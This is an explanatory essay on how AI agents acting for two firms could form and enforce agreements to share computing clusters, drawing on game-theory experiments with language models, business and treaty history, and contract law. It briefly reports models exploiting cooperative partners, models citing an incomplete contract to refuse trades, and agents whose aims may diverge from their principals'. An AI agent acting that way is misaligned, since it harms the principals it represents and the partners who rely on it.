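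In return, both firms give up control of their machines for the month. They have to trust the mediator to follow its rule and to keep out intruders, who could otherwise take over two clusters at once. A badly designed rule is also dangerous, because if the mediator lends on behalf of a firm that delegates alone, the other firm can defect and collect 3 units. And if the studio's staff can ignore the mediator's instructions, those instructions are only recommendations. Tewolde and colleagues point out that third-party recommendations can't resolve this kind of dilemma, because each side still does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

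### Software that blocks a breach

Software can also leave decisions to the agents and disable only the actions that their agreement forbids. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) tried this with agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Three players each began with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player either gave one of these chips to another player or threw it away. When all players had used up their own chips, whoever held the most chips won a prize of 1, split equally in a tie.

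Two players who swap chips can beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would rather receive chips without giving any. Without contracts, the agents learned to throw all their chips away, so all three tied and got 1/3 each.

Hughes and colleagues then let the players make offers, each naming a partner and a move for each of them. When two players' offers matched, the software blocked them from making any other move. Two agents that could sign such contracts learned to swap chips and consistently shut out a third agent that couldn't.

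In another version, the software didn't block breaches. An agent that signed had six time steps to make the promised move, or it lost 1 point, as much as the entire prize. Untrained agents act at random, so they would break many contracts and learn that signing leads to penalties. To keep them from giving up on contracts, the researchers forced them to make some offers during training. The agents eventually learned to swap chips, but less than when software blocked breaches, probably because they didn't always keep their contracts.

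Using software to block breaches leaves nothing to prove or punish, but it is rigid. If a fire destroys half of the studio's cluster, software that has reserved a hundred machines for the forecaster will keep them reserved unless the agents have included an exception. Both firms also have to trust whoever writes and runs the software. It can enforce only what it controls, so it can't stop the studio's staff from pulling out a cable or make an agent honest about how urgently it needs help.

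Christoffersen and colleagues add that agents will accept such a contract only if the actions themselves benefit everyone who signs. No agent in Cleanup would agree to clean the river for nothing in return, so the contract must also include a payment when one agent does a favour for the others.

### Comparing the mechanisms with language models

The agents in these older experiments had to learn each game through long training. Tewolde and colleagues instead gave language models a written description of the rules. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the lending game, the models played three other games:

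- **Public goods.** Each of three players has 1 unit and can keep it or put it into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

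The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Each player had instructions to maximise its own points. They played in every possible combination, three times each.

Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 and saw their last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and players saw their new partner's recent record. In an extended version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, each player proposed a rule for a mediator, and under contracts, each proposed a set of side payments. The players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one, but a contract took effect only if everyone signed.

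The table gives average points. The "overall" column rescales the games so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the overall score after a simulated process in which successful models spread.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Overall | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | – |
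| Everyone cooperates | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | – |
| No mechanism | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended records | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

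#### Why contracts and mediation did best

Once everyone has signed a good contract, an agent no longer has to guess what its partner will do, because cooperating is its best choice either way. The group also needs only one good proposal, and most were good. Of the contracts the models proposed, 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 94 per cent in the public goods game made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Mediation did slightly worse overall because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

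However, the ranking depends heavily on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did almost as well as contracts, and in the trust game it did best. It fell behind in the public goods game, where three players have to coordinate, and in the traveller's dilemma. In both, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. Two firms that lend each other machines face something closer to the prisoner's dilemma, so the overall scores probably overstate how much a contract would add to their repeated dealings.

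#### Why changing partners hurt

The models didn't use their partners' records to sustain cooperation, although in theory good records can support it between changing partners as well as repetition does between the same two. In the reputation setting, 58 per cent of their written reasoning expressed doubts about the partner's intentions, and none mentioned reciprocity. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

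The extended records made cooperation rarer, even though they let a player distinguish a cheat from someone who defected only to punish a cheat. This may be because the models handle long histories badly. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that a few defectors can undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing.

The models also did not respond to the chance of another round as the theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition worked about equally well with a continuation probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Under reputation with the simpler records, the average fell from 1.54 points at 0.7 to 1.32 at 0.9.

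#### What selection did

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Without a mechanism, selection reduced the already low level of cooperation. GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most games, lost its users to models that exploited it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to almost 1, because models that cooperated reliably earned more from each other than erratic models could.

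This is good news for principals who choose agents purely by their earnings, provided the mechanism is already in place. But the calculation only reuses results from recorded matches between six models, so it can't show what would happen if someone built a new model to exploit the others.

Contracts also helped some models at the expense of others. In the public goods game before selection, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than if everyone had fully cooperated. The margins of error are wide, especially for Claude, but the risk is real because reliable enforcement also binds agents to bad contracts.

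### When the enforcer makes mistakes

Enforcement in these experiments was more reliable than two real firms could count on. In CoopEval, the software tracked every move and made every payment automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues note that agents in their setup cannot break a contract, because the contract is part of the agents' rewards. Even the Diplomacy agents, which could break their deals, could always detect with certainty when another player had done so. None of these experiments included a judge that made mistakes, so they don't show how much cooperation would survive one.

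A penalty deters cheating only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose the judge catches a share d of breaches and wrongly convicts an honest firm with probability f each month. Because honest firms also risk the penalty, cheating raises the risk of a penalty by only d − f, and the penalty must be at least 1/(d − f) to deter a breach worth 1 unit. The side payment of 1.5 units therefore works only if d − f is at least 2/3. A judge that catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly convicts 10 per cent of honest firms is just good enough. If it wrongly convicts 20 per cent, defection dominates again.

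A higher penalty can make up for a poor judge, but honest firms then pay more when the judge wrongly rules against them. The next table returns to the deposit. It assumes that 40 per cent of breaches are caught and that neither firm receives a lost deposit.

| Honest firms wrongly convicted each month | Smallest deposit that deters a breach | Average monthly loss to an honest firm |
|---|---|---|
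| 0% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |

At an error rate of 20 per cent, an honest firm loses as much through mistakes as it gains from the agreement. Mistakes do less harm with side payments, because the mistaken payments cancel out over time if the judge is equally likely to wrong either firm.

A judge may also be corrupt. A studio about to lose a deposit of 2.5 units would pay a bribe of up to 2.5 units to keep it. The judge will refuse only if its reputation and future fees are worth more than the bribe. The same comparison determines whether the two agents keep their own promises.

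Evidence on fallible judges is limited. A language model interpreted the contracts written in ordinary language in CT-Bench, but Wyse and colleagues attribute those contracts' poor results to the form of the terms, not to errors by the judge.

Even an honest and careful judge can't enforce many terms, because nobody can prove a breach. The theorem about contracts doesn't apply to these terms, since it requires everyone to observe the whole game. Enforcing only the measurable terms can even worsen compliance with the others. For example, if the studio has to pay for every machine that arrives late, it may deliver a hundred on time but choose its slowest ones.

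Ending cooperation has the advantage of requiring no proof. If the forecaster's agent suspects that the studio is sending slow machines on purpose, it can lend fewer of its own next month without convincing anyone else.

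## How companies, merchants and states handle the same problems

Companies often respond to a broken promise by complaining or ordering less next time, even though they could sue. Merchants and states have had to manage with less help from courts. All three have had far longer than AI agents to learn which arrangements last.

### Companies that rarely look at their contracts

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. The larger companies planned their big deals carefully. For routine orders, the buyer typically sent a form with its terms printed on the back, the seller replied with its own form, and nobody compared the two. One packaging maker sampled its orders from four years and found that in 59.5 to 75 per cent of them, it and its customers had not agreed on terms or had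 not formed a binding contract. Buyers and sellers nearly always agreed on the goods and the price but disagreed, usually without noticing, about what would happen if something went wrong.

When something went wrong, the businesspeople Macaulay interviewed seldom turned to the law. One purchasing agent told him that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel if they covered the seller's main expenses, although contract law would have made them pay the lost profit too. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers he asked about disputes had ever been in a case that went to trial.

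Other pressures kept these firms honest. Sellers wanted repeat orders. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have known each other for 25 years, and a salesman who had to face an angry customer would put pressure on his own factory. News of bad suppliers spread at trade meetings and country clubs.

Some of the businessmen thought detailed contracts did harm, because a partner with a long list of duties may do only what is on the list. The language models that Wyse and colleagues tested similarly cited an incomplete contract to refuse further trades.

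Firms did write detailed contracts when the work was complex and long, or when a failure could cause great damage. The sales manager who negotiated a contract could also use it inside the firm, to tell the factory what to make and to stop his own salesmen from conceding too much. The forecaster might similarly put its terms in writing to instruct whichever model runs its agent next year.

*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) gives a theory of such unwritten understandings. It defines a relational contract as an informal agreement sustained by the value of the future relationship. Like Telser's agreements, a relational contract must be self-enforcing. Its advantage over a formal contract is that it can depend on things only the two parties can see. For example, the forecaster's agent would know within minutes whether the studio had lent its fastest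 machines, while a court might never find out.

Their main result is that the temptation to break a promise depends on who owns what. Suppose the forecaster promises the studio a bonus of 10 units for finishing a difficult simulation on time, and expects 9 units from future dealings if it keeps its word. If the results arrive on the forecaster's own disks, it can use them without paying the bonus, which gains it 10 units and loses it 9. But if the studio keeps the results until it gets the bonus, and a rival forecaster would buy them for 7, the forecaster can't get them for less than 7. Cheating then saves it at most 3 units, less than the 9 it would lose, so it keeps the promise. The drawback is that the studio has a reason to spend effort making the results useful to the rival, to improve its own bargaining position.

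In 2002 Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger tested whether formal contracts damage trust, as some of Macaulay's businessmen feared, by surveying managers whose companies bought information services from outside firms. Managers with more customised contracts also reported more cooperative relationships, and those who had both were more satisfied with the service. Poppo and Zenger concluded that contracts and trust support each other. The survey relied on managers' own ratings, so it can't rule out that companies simply take more care over everything, including contracts, when a relationship is going well. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe work on one way contracts could help, by making it easier for two firms to adapt informally as events unfold. On this evidence, the forecaster needn't worry that asking for written terms will spoil its relationship with the studio.

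### A judge with no power to collect

The firms in Wisconsin expected to deal with each other again, but a medieval merchant could sell bad cloth at a fair and never see the buyer afterwards. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled how a private judge could keep such merchants honest without the power to make them pay damages.

In the model, each trader meets a new partner every round and never meets the same one twice. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can observe other people's trades. Without a judge, everyone cheats. The judge changes each round as follows:

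1. Before trading, each trader may pay the judge to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. The victim of a cheat may pay to complain, but only after having asked in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays them or refuses.
6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any judgment that remains unpaid.

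Traders who follow the system refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who didn't ask in step 1. The rest follows from self-interest, as an example shows. The payoffs are the lending payoffs minus 1, so two honest traders get 1 each, two cheats get nothing, and a lone cheat gets 2. As in one of the cases Milgrom and colleagues work out, a query and a complaint each cost 0.5, and a payment loses half its value in the transfer. Suppose also that the chance of another trade is always 0.8 and that the judge orders cheats to pay 1.5.

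A trader who has cheated can expect four more trades, each worth 0.5 after the cost of the query, so a clean record is worth 2 and the cheat will pay 1.5 to keep it. The victim will therefore complain, since complaining costs 0.5 and brings in 0.75. Cheating then gains 1 and costs 1.5, so both traders are honest. A trader who skips the query can't complain, so the partner will cheat and the trader will earn nothing. It is better to spend 0.5 on a query and earn 1.

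Each trader makes a query to protect itself, but also learns from it whom to shun on behalf of earlier victims. In this example, the award must cost the cheat at least 1 to deter cheating and cover the victim's expenses, and at most 2 because the cheat would refuse to pay more. As long as everyone follows the system, nobody has to complain or pay damages, so the queries are the only running cost.

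Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, emphasises how little information the law merchant system requires. Traders need to know only whether a partner has unpaid damages, whereas the Bitcoin blockchain holds the entire history of transactions. Sharing so little might also suit language models, since Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less when they saw longer records. And because paying the damages clears a trader's name, a brief period of bad conduct needn't permanently harm an agent's reputation.

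Milgrom and colleagues also consider a corrupt judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Suppose traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand in every later round. In the example, a trader who refuses loses one trade but keeps a record worth 2. A trader who pays has no future earnings to protect and can make at most 1.5, minus the bribe, by cheating the next partner. Traders therefore refuse, and the judge loses a fee by asking and gains nothing. Bribes seem harder to prevent when a trader really has an unpaid judgment and wants the judge to hide it.

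The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. Milgrom and colleagues drew partly on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the 13th century. But *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) concludes that public authorities enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Foreign merchants could take some cases to town or church courts instead, and this competition gave the courts a reason to be impartial.

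Even the threat of a boycott could come from a ruler. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The model is still a useful design for agents, but its best-known example isn't good evidence that such a system works without public courts to back it up.

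### States and their treaties

States have no court that can reliably make them keep their agreements. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions still help states cooperate because they supply information. They define what counts as a breach, and they collect reports on who has complied. They also bring the same states together over many issues, so a state that cheats on one can lose goodwill on the others.

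#### A long future makes bargaining harder

States have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon pointed out that expecting to deal with each other for a long time helps states enforce a deal but can make it harder to agree on one. Each state has more to lose by cheating, but the choice of deal also matters more, so each has a stronger reason to hold out for better terms.

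The two clusters could have the same difficulty. Suppose the studio proposes even lending, which gives each firm 2 units a month, while the forecaster insists on lending only two months in three, which would give it 2.33. Until they agree, each gets 1. If the forecaster is sure that the studio will eventually give in, holding out is worthwhile for up to two months when δ is 0.9, and for up to 28 months when δ is 0.99. In the second case, two stubborn agents could bargain for longer than a two-year agreement would last.

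Barbara Koremenos, who has studied a large random sample of treaties, found that states more often choose a limited term when they are unsure how the benefits will turn out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A state risks less by accepting an imperfect deal when the first term is short, so it should have less reason to hold out for a better one.

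An escape clause might let a state protect an industry from a sudden rise in imports. A good escape clause requires the state to give something in return, such as compensation for the other side. Otherwise, the state could claim an emergency whenever keeping the agreement was inconvenient. Only about half of the treaties that Koremenos examined have a procedure for settling disputes. States are more likely to include one when they are strongly tempted to cheat or can't easily see what the others are doing.

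#### Breach and changed circumstances

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for questions a treaty leaves open. Parties must perform their treaties in good faith. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty, wholly or in part. A breach is material if the party rejects the treaty without a valid ground or violates a provision essential to its purpose.

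Changed circumstances excuse a party from its obligations only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A party also can't rely on a change that it caused by its own breach.

If the lending agreement had similar rules, the forecaster couldn't cancel it just because 97 machines arrived instead of 100, but it could cancel if the studio refused to lend during storms. The studio also couldn't use a model upgrade as an excuse, because everyone expects models to change.

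A dispute over dams on the Danube shows how these rules work when a party disappears. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build the dams together. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992, citing political changes and new environmental knowledge, among other reasons. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the treaty was still in force. Czechoslovakia had split in two by then, but the court held that the treaty bound Slovakia because the treaty's obligations were attached to the territory. An agreement between AI agents about a computer cluster could likewise bind whichever model runs the cluster.

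#### Inspection under New START

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side check the other without learning all its secrets. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, and their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Each missile also had a unique number, which made it harder to pass one off as another.

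Each side could make up to ten inspections of this type a year. If one side had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. The forecaster's agent could use the same method by asking the studio's agent to declare what every machine is doing and then checking a few machines at random.

Inspectors are useful while both sides want an agreement to last, but they have no remedy when one side refuses to let them in. Inspections under the treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding some of its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

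### What transfers to agents

The table compares these arrangements with an agreement between two AI agents.

| | Companies | Merchants in the model | States | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting identity** | Registered firms, with staff who may know each other for decades | One permanent name per trader, by assumption | States outlast their governments | Operators can copy, reset or replace agents, but the principal may last |
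| **Authority to bind** | Officers and staff, within company rules | Traders bind themselves | Leaders or authorised envoys, often with approval from parliament | Whatever the principal has granted |
| **Monitoring** | Tests of the goods and contact between staff | A query about unpaid judgments | Reports and inspections | Signed logs, attestation and frequent tests |
| **Sanctions** | Fewer orders, a bad reputation, occasionally a lawsuit | No honest trade with debtors | Suspension, matching measures, withdrawal | Suspension, and money penalties if someone provides the money |
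| **Amendment** | Informal, often by telephone | None, since each trade is separate | New talks, renewal dates | Within seconds, unless the terms limit it |
| **Settlement of disputes** | Negotiation first, lawyers last | The judge | Talks, or a court that both sides accept | A third party that both agents accept, or the principals |

Agents are easy to copy, so a register of unpaid judgments would have to list their principals, as would any other system of lasting names. The judge would also have to check that the studio hadn't set up a new company to escape its debts.

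A different problem arises when an agent has no assets, because it can't pay damages even if a clean record is worth more to it than the award. Milgrom and colleagues describe a milder version, in which traders' wealth is in land or other things that are hard to transfer. Suppose that in the example above a payment lost 80 per cent of its value instead of half. To cover the victim's cost of complaining, the cheat would have to pay 2.5, which is more than a clean record is worth, so victims would stop complaining and everyone would cheat. For an agent with no assets, the money has to come from its principal or from a deposit.

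Relational contracts seem the most vulnerable to resets. Much of what the Wisconsin firms relied on existed only in people's heads, such as who owed whom a favour and how late was too late. If the studio's agent loses its memory, it loses these understandings. Good logs would help a lot, since a new model can read two years of messages much faster than a new human purchasing agent can. But the model would still have to infer customs that nobody wrote down, and its understanding of them might differ from that of the forecaster's agent. Companies also can't count on an AI agent to dislike angry customers the way a salesman does.

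Treaty rules should transfer better to AI agents. States have long had to bind governments that didn't sign the original text, so their treaties assign duties to the state, define serious breaches and set notice periods. These rules also work when a new model replaces the one that made the agreement. They stop working if the agent's principal can vanish, because they rely on the fact that a state can't dissolve itself and reopen under another name.

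Arms inspection methods work for AI agents only if they check things that are hard to fake. A missile takes a long time to build and is hard to move unnoticed, but an operator can start a hundred more agents as soon as an inspection ends. Counting the studio's agents would therefore be pointless. The forecaster should instead ask for terms covering the studio's machines and electricity use, which are much harder to fake.

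### Would cheap agents make these institutions unnecessary?

Many of these arrangements exist because information and negotiation are expensive. Businessmen leave gaps in contracts partly because filling them takes lawyers and weeks of letters, and the private judge saves merchants from having to track down a partner's earlier partners. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets helps explain why firms exist. Buyers have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor whether the other side complies. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), named after Coase, argues that AI agents could do all of this at a dramatically lower cost. Cheaper identity checks and enforcement would then make it possible to use market designs that had been attractive only in theory.

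If this is right, many agents may not need treaty-like agreements. The forecaster's agent could rent each machine by the minute from whichever firm was cheapest, test it while it worked and pay as it went, so a dishonest firm could take only a minute's rent. For standard machines in a quiet week, this seems better than a two-year agreement.

Milgrom and colleagues suggest that state courts had an advantage over private judges because merchants no longer had to pay to check a partner's record before every trade. If AI agents can make these checks for almost nothing, that advantage disappears, and private registers might compete with courts again.

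However, cheap information can't replace the expectation of future dealings. With the costs in the example, the private judge's system works only if δ is at least 2/3. Even if queries, complaints and payments were all free, δ would still have to be at least 1/2, as in the original lending game. A perfect register would not deter an operator that plans to close its business next week.

Being able to find new partners easily can even make promises weaker. Baker and colleagues show that, within a firm, being able to fall back on an ordinary market can rule out every worthwhile relational contract, because whoever breaks a promise then loses too little. The same can happen in lending. At a δ of 0.9, a firm that cheats and then has to manage alone gains 1 unit and loses 9. But if its agent can quickly find other partners and still make 1.9 units a month, the firm loses only 0.9 units and does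 better by cheating. To avoid this, agents that can find partners easily would also need a shared record of breaches.

Faster negotiation can also spread misunderstandings. In *Trust at Machine Speed*, Chiu imagines an agent ordering 500 units of a chemical from a seller's agent, which confirms the order but matches it to a product of slightly different purity. The agents then settle delivery and payment, and their logs show agreement at every step until the wrong chemical arrives. The example is invented, and Chiu wants to build infrastructure to prevent such problems, but the mix-up closely resembles the two conflicting forms that clerks in Wisconsin filed together.

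Chiu's remedy is a clearinghouse, modelled on the one that began when London bank clerks met in a tavern in the 1770s to exchange cheques. It would check who each agent represents, watch for misunderstandings and make sure both sides carry out the deal. So cheap agents might create demand for a new institution while making others less necessary.

Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about the overall effect. They expect agents to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They also warn that markets may work badly even if it makes sense for each person to use an agent, especially when agents don't fully share their principals' aims or one side knows more than the other.

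Renting by the minute also can't give the forecaster priority during a storm, which is what it most wants from the studio. When a hurricane approaches, every forecaster on the coast needs machines at once, and the price by the minute is likely to rise sharply. The forecaster can avoid this only by reserving machines in advance from someone who will still hand them over when another customer offers more.

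## Who authorises and supervises such agreements

When the agents reserve machines months ahead, they commit property that belongs to the two firms. If the studio's agent promises a hundred machines for the hurricane season and the studio then sells them to someone else, the forecaster can claim compensation only if the promise bound the studio.

### Whom an agent's promise binds

An AI agent is not a legal person. It can't own anything, owe anything or appear in court, so an agreement it makes can bind only its principal, if it binds anyone. Legislators addressed some aspects of such agreements long before language models existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing, a rule reproduced in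 the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. The federal rule in the U.S. Code protects such a contract only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but doesn't specify when that is the case.

The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) answers this more fully. UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, drafted it for countries to copy into their own law, so it has no force until they do. It lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attributing a program's actions. If they haven't, it attributes an action to whoever uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. If the studio's agent mistakenly offers 1,000 machines instead of 100, the studio has made that offer.

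An optional article softens this rule. The forecaster couldn't rely on the offer if the studio had no reason to expect it and the forecaster knew or should have known that. A cluster of 400 machines can't supply 1,000, so the forecaster probably couldn't rely on this offer.

The Model Law also covers changes to a contract and its performance, so two agents that settle by message how to make up for a lost night of rendering may be amending a binding contract without anyone at either firm noticing. Firms that want such arrangements to stay informal should say so in their framework contract, for example by agreeing that only messages signed with a particular key can change the contract.

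American lawyers would also turn to the law on human agents. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* describes three ways this law could make a principal responsible. The studio may have given its agent actual authority, through instructions or by repeatedly letting it do the same thing. The agent may have had apparent authority, because the studio's conduct led the forecaster to believe the agent could make the deal. Or the studio may have ratified an unauthorised deal by knowingly accepting the benefits, for instance by running its film on machines that the forecaster lent in return.

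### What courts have decided

The leading case on contracts between programs arose from a malfunction at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 19 April 2017, Quoine's own mistake left the exchange with almost no prices on offer. Its system then bought ether for some customers at the best price available. The few remaining sellers included a trading firm, B2C2, whose program was selling at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

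The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the trades were valid contracts. Quoine had argued that the buyers made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Neither side's staff knew about the trades when they happened, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. It asked whether he had expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he had set out to profit from that. The majority thought he had not. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised at once that something had gone wrong.

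Both trading programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always led to the same output, but a language model works differently. If the studio's agent talks the forecaster's agent into a terrible price, no programmer chose that price or foresaw the conversation, so the court's test is hard to apply. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on mistake in Singapore law, discusses this problem. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* raises another doubt, citing the legal scholar Lauren Scholz's argument that vague instructions to a program may not show enough intention to make a promise. An instruction such as "lend when it seems sensible" might be too vague. The Model Law avoids the difficulty by covering both deterministic and non-deterministic programs and attributing their actions to the user.

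Companies have rarely succeeded in blaming their software. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal member's, although The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes it to Air Canada.

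Moffatt v. Air Canada is weaker support for contracts made by agents than its fame suggests, because it came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned careless information, not a contract. McCarthy Tétrault's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), adds that the airline offered no evidence of how it had tested the chatbot and apparently didn't rely on any disclaimer. The commentary also cites a 1972 case closer to the lending agreement, in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

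### Rulings and bills from 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, a US court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site, Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* reports. The court found that the agent may have broken a federal anti-hacking law even though Amazon's customers had authorised it. An appeals court overturned the order in August. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) concludes that hacking claims will now be harder to sustain when an agent works through the customer's own account and device. Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service. The forecaster's permission may therefore not be enough for its agent to use the studio's booking system if the studio's terms forbid it.

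The company that built an agent may also be liable. In a lawsuit over hiring software, a US court let claims proceed on the theory that the vendor, Workday, had acted as its customers' agent when it screened applicants. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* reports that much of the case survived a further ruling in June 2026, but also that vendors' contracts often pass the cost back to the customer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one AI provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, which Congress hasn't passed, would instead make both the builders and the businesses that run agents liable when those agents hack something.

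No court appears to have ruled on a lasting agreement between two agents built on language models. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* also finds no binding authority in US or EU law on the narrower question of whether an agent that uses a service accepts the service's posted terms on behalf of its principal.

### Limiting what an agent may sign

Even before the courts settle these questions, a firm can give its agent a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may agree to. The studio's mandate might allow loans of up to 100 machines a month and commitments of up to three months, and expire at the end of the year. The studio's agent can show the mandate to the forecaster, which then has no excuse for relying on a promise the mandate doesn't cover.

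The studio can publish the kinds of commitment its agent may make and keep any price limits in its mandate private, because the forecaster's agent could exploit them.

Limits on single deals are also easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that may spend up to $10,000 per deal without permission can sign eleven contracts for $9,000 each. The mandate therefore needs a limit on the total of all open commitments, including promises that cost nothing today but may prove very expensive later, such as a promise of priority in every storm.

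Payment companies already use mandates for purchases. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* describes a Mastercard system, launched in June 2026, that ties each agent to a verified principal and to programmed spending limits. However, these mandates govern payments, and two clusters could lend each other machines for years without making a payment.

### When a person should approve

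Above some value, a person should approve the deal. Suppose a review costs c, a share e of the agent's deals are faulty, the reviewer catches a share d of those, and a faulty deal loses its whole value v. A review is worth its cost when

e × d × v ≥ c.

If a review costs $60, 2 per cent of deals are faulty and the reviewer catches half of them, the firm should review deals worth $6,000 or more. Reviewing smaller deals as well could backfire, because someone who sees hundreds of harmless contracts a day stops reading them closely. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of the faulty deals, a review isn't worth $60 until the deal is worth $30,000.

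People should approve a deal before the agent signs it, because a manager's power to cancel it afterwards would weaken the agent's promise. But approval is slow, and a storm may arrive first. The firms could approve the storm terms in advance, so that the agents only have to apply them.

### Identifying, recording and stopping agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, covers controls that one firm can't build alone. The paper defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. This infrastructure is meant to tie actions to particular agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

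For the first purpose, Chan and colleagues propose IDs for agents, certification of an agent's properties, and a link from the agent to a legal person. To shape interactions, they propose devices that help agents commit themselves, and oversight layers that let a person or program watch an agent and step in. For repairs, they suggest incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions.

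Quoine rolled back the trades, and the court held that doing so breached the contract. A rollback is safe only if both parties have agreed beforehand who may order one and how soon they must do so.

Registration would let the firms look up which principal answers for an agent. An expiry date limits the damage from an agent that its principal has forgotten about. If the agreement outlasts the agent's mandate, the studio must still provide the machines, but its agent cannot change the terms until someone renews the mandate.

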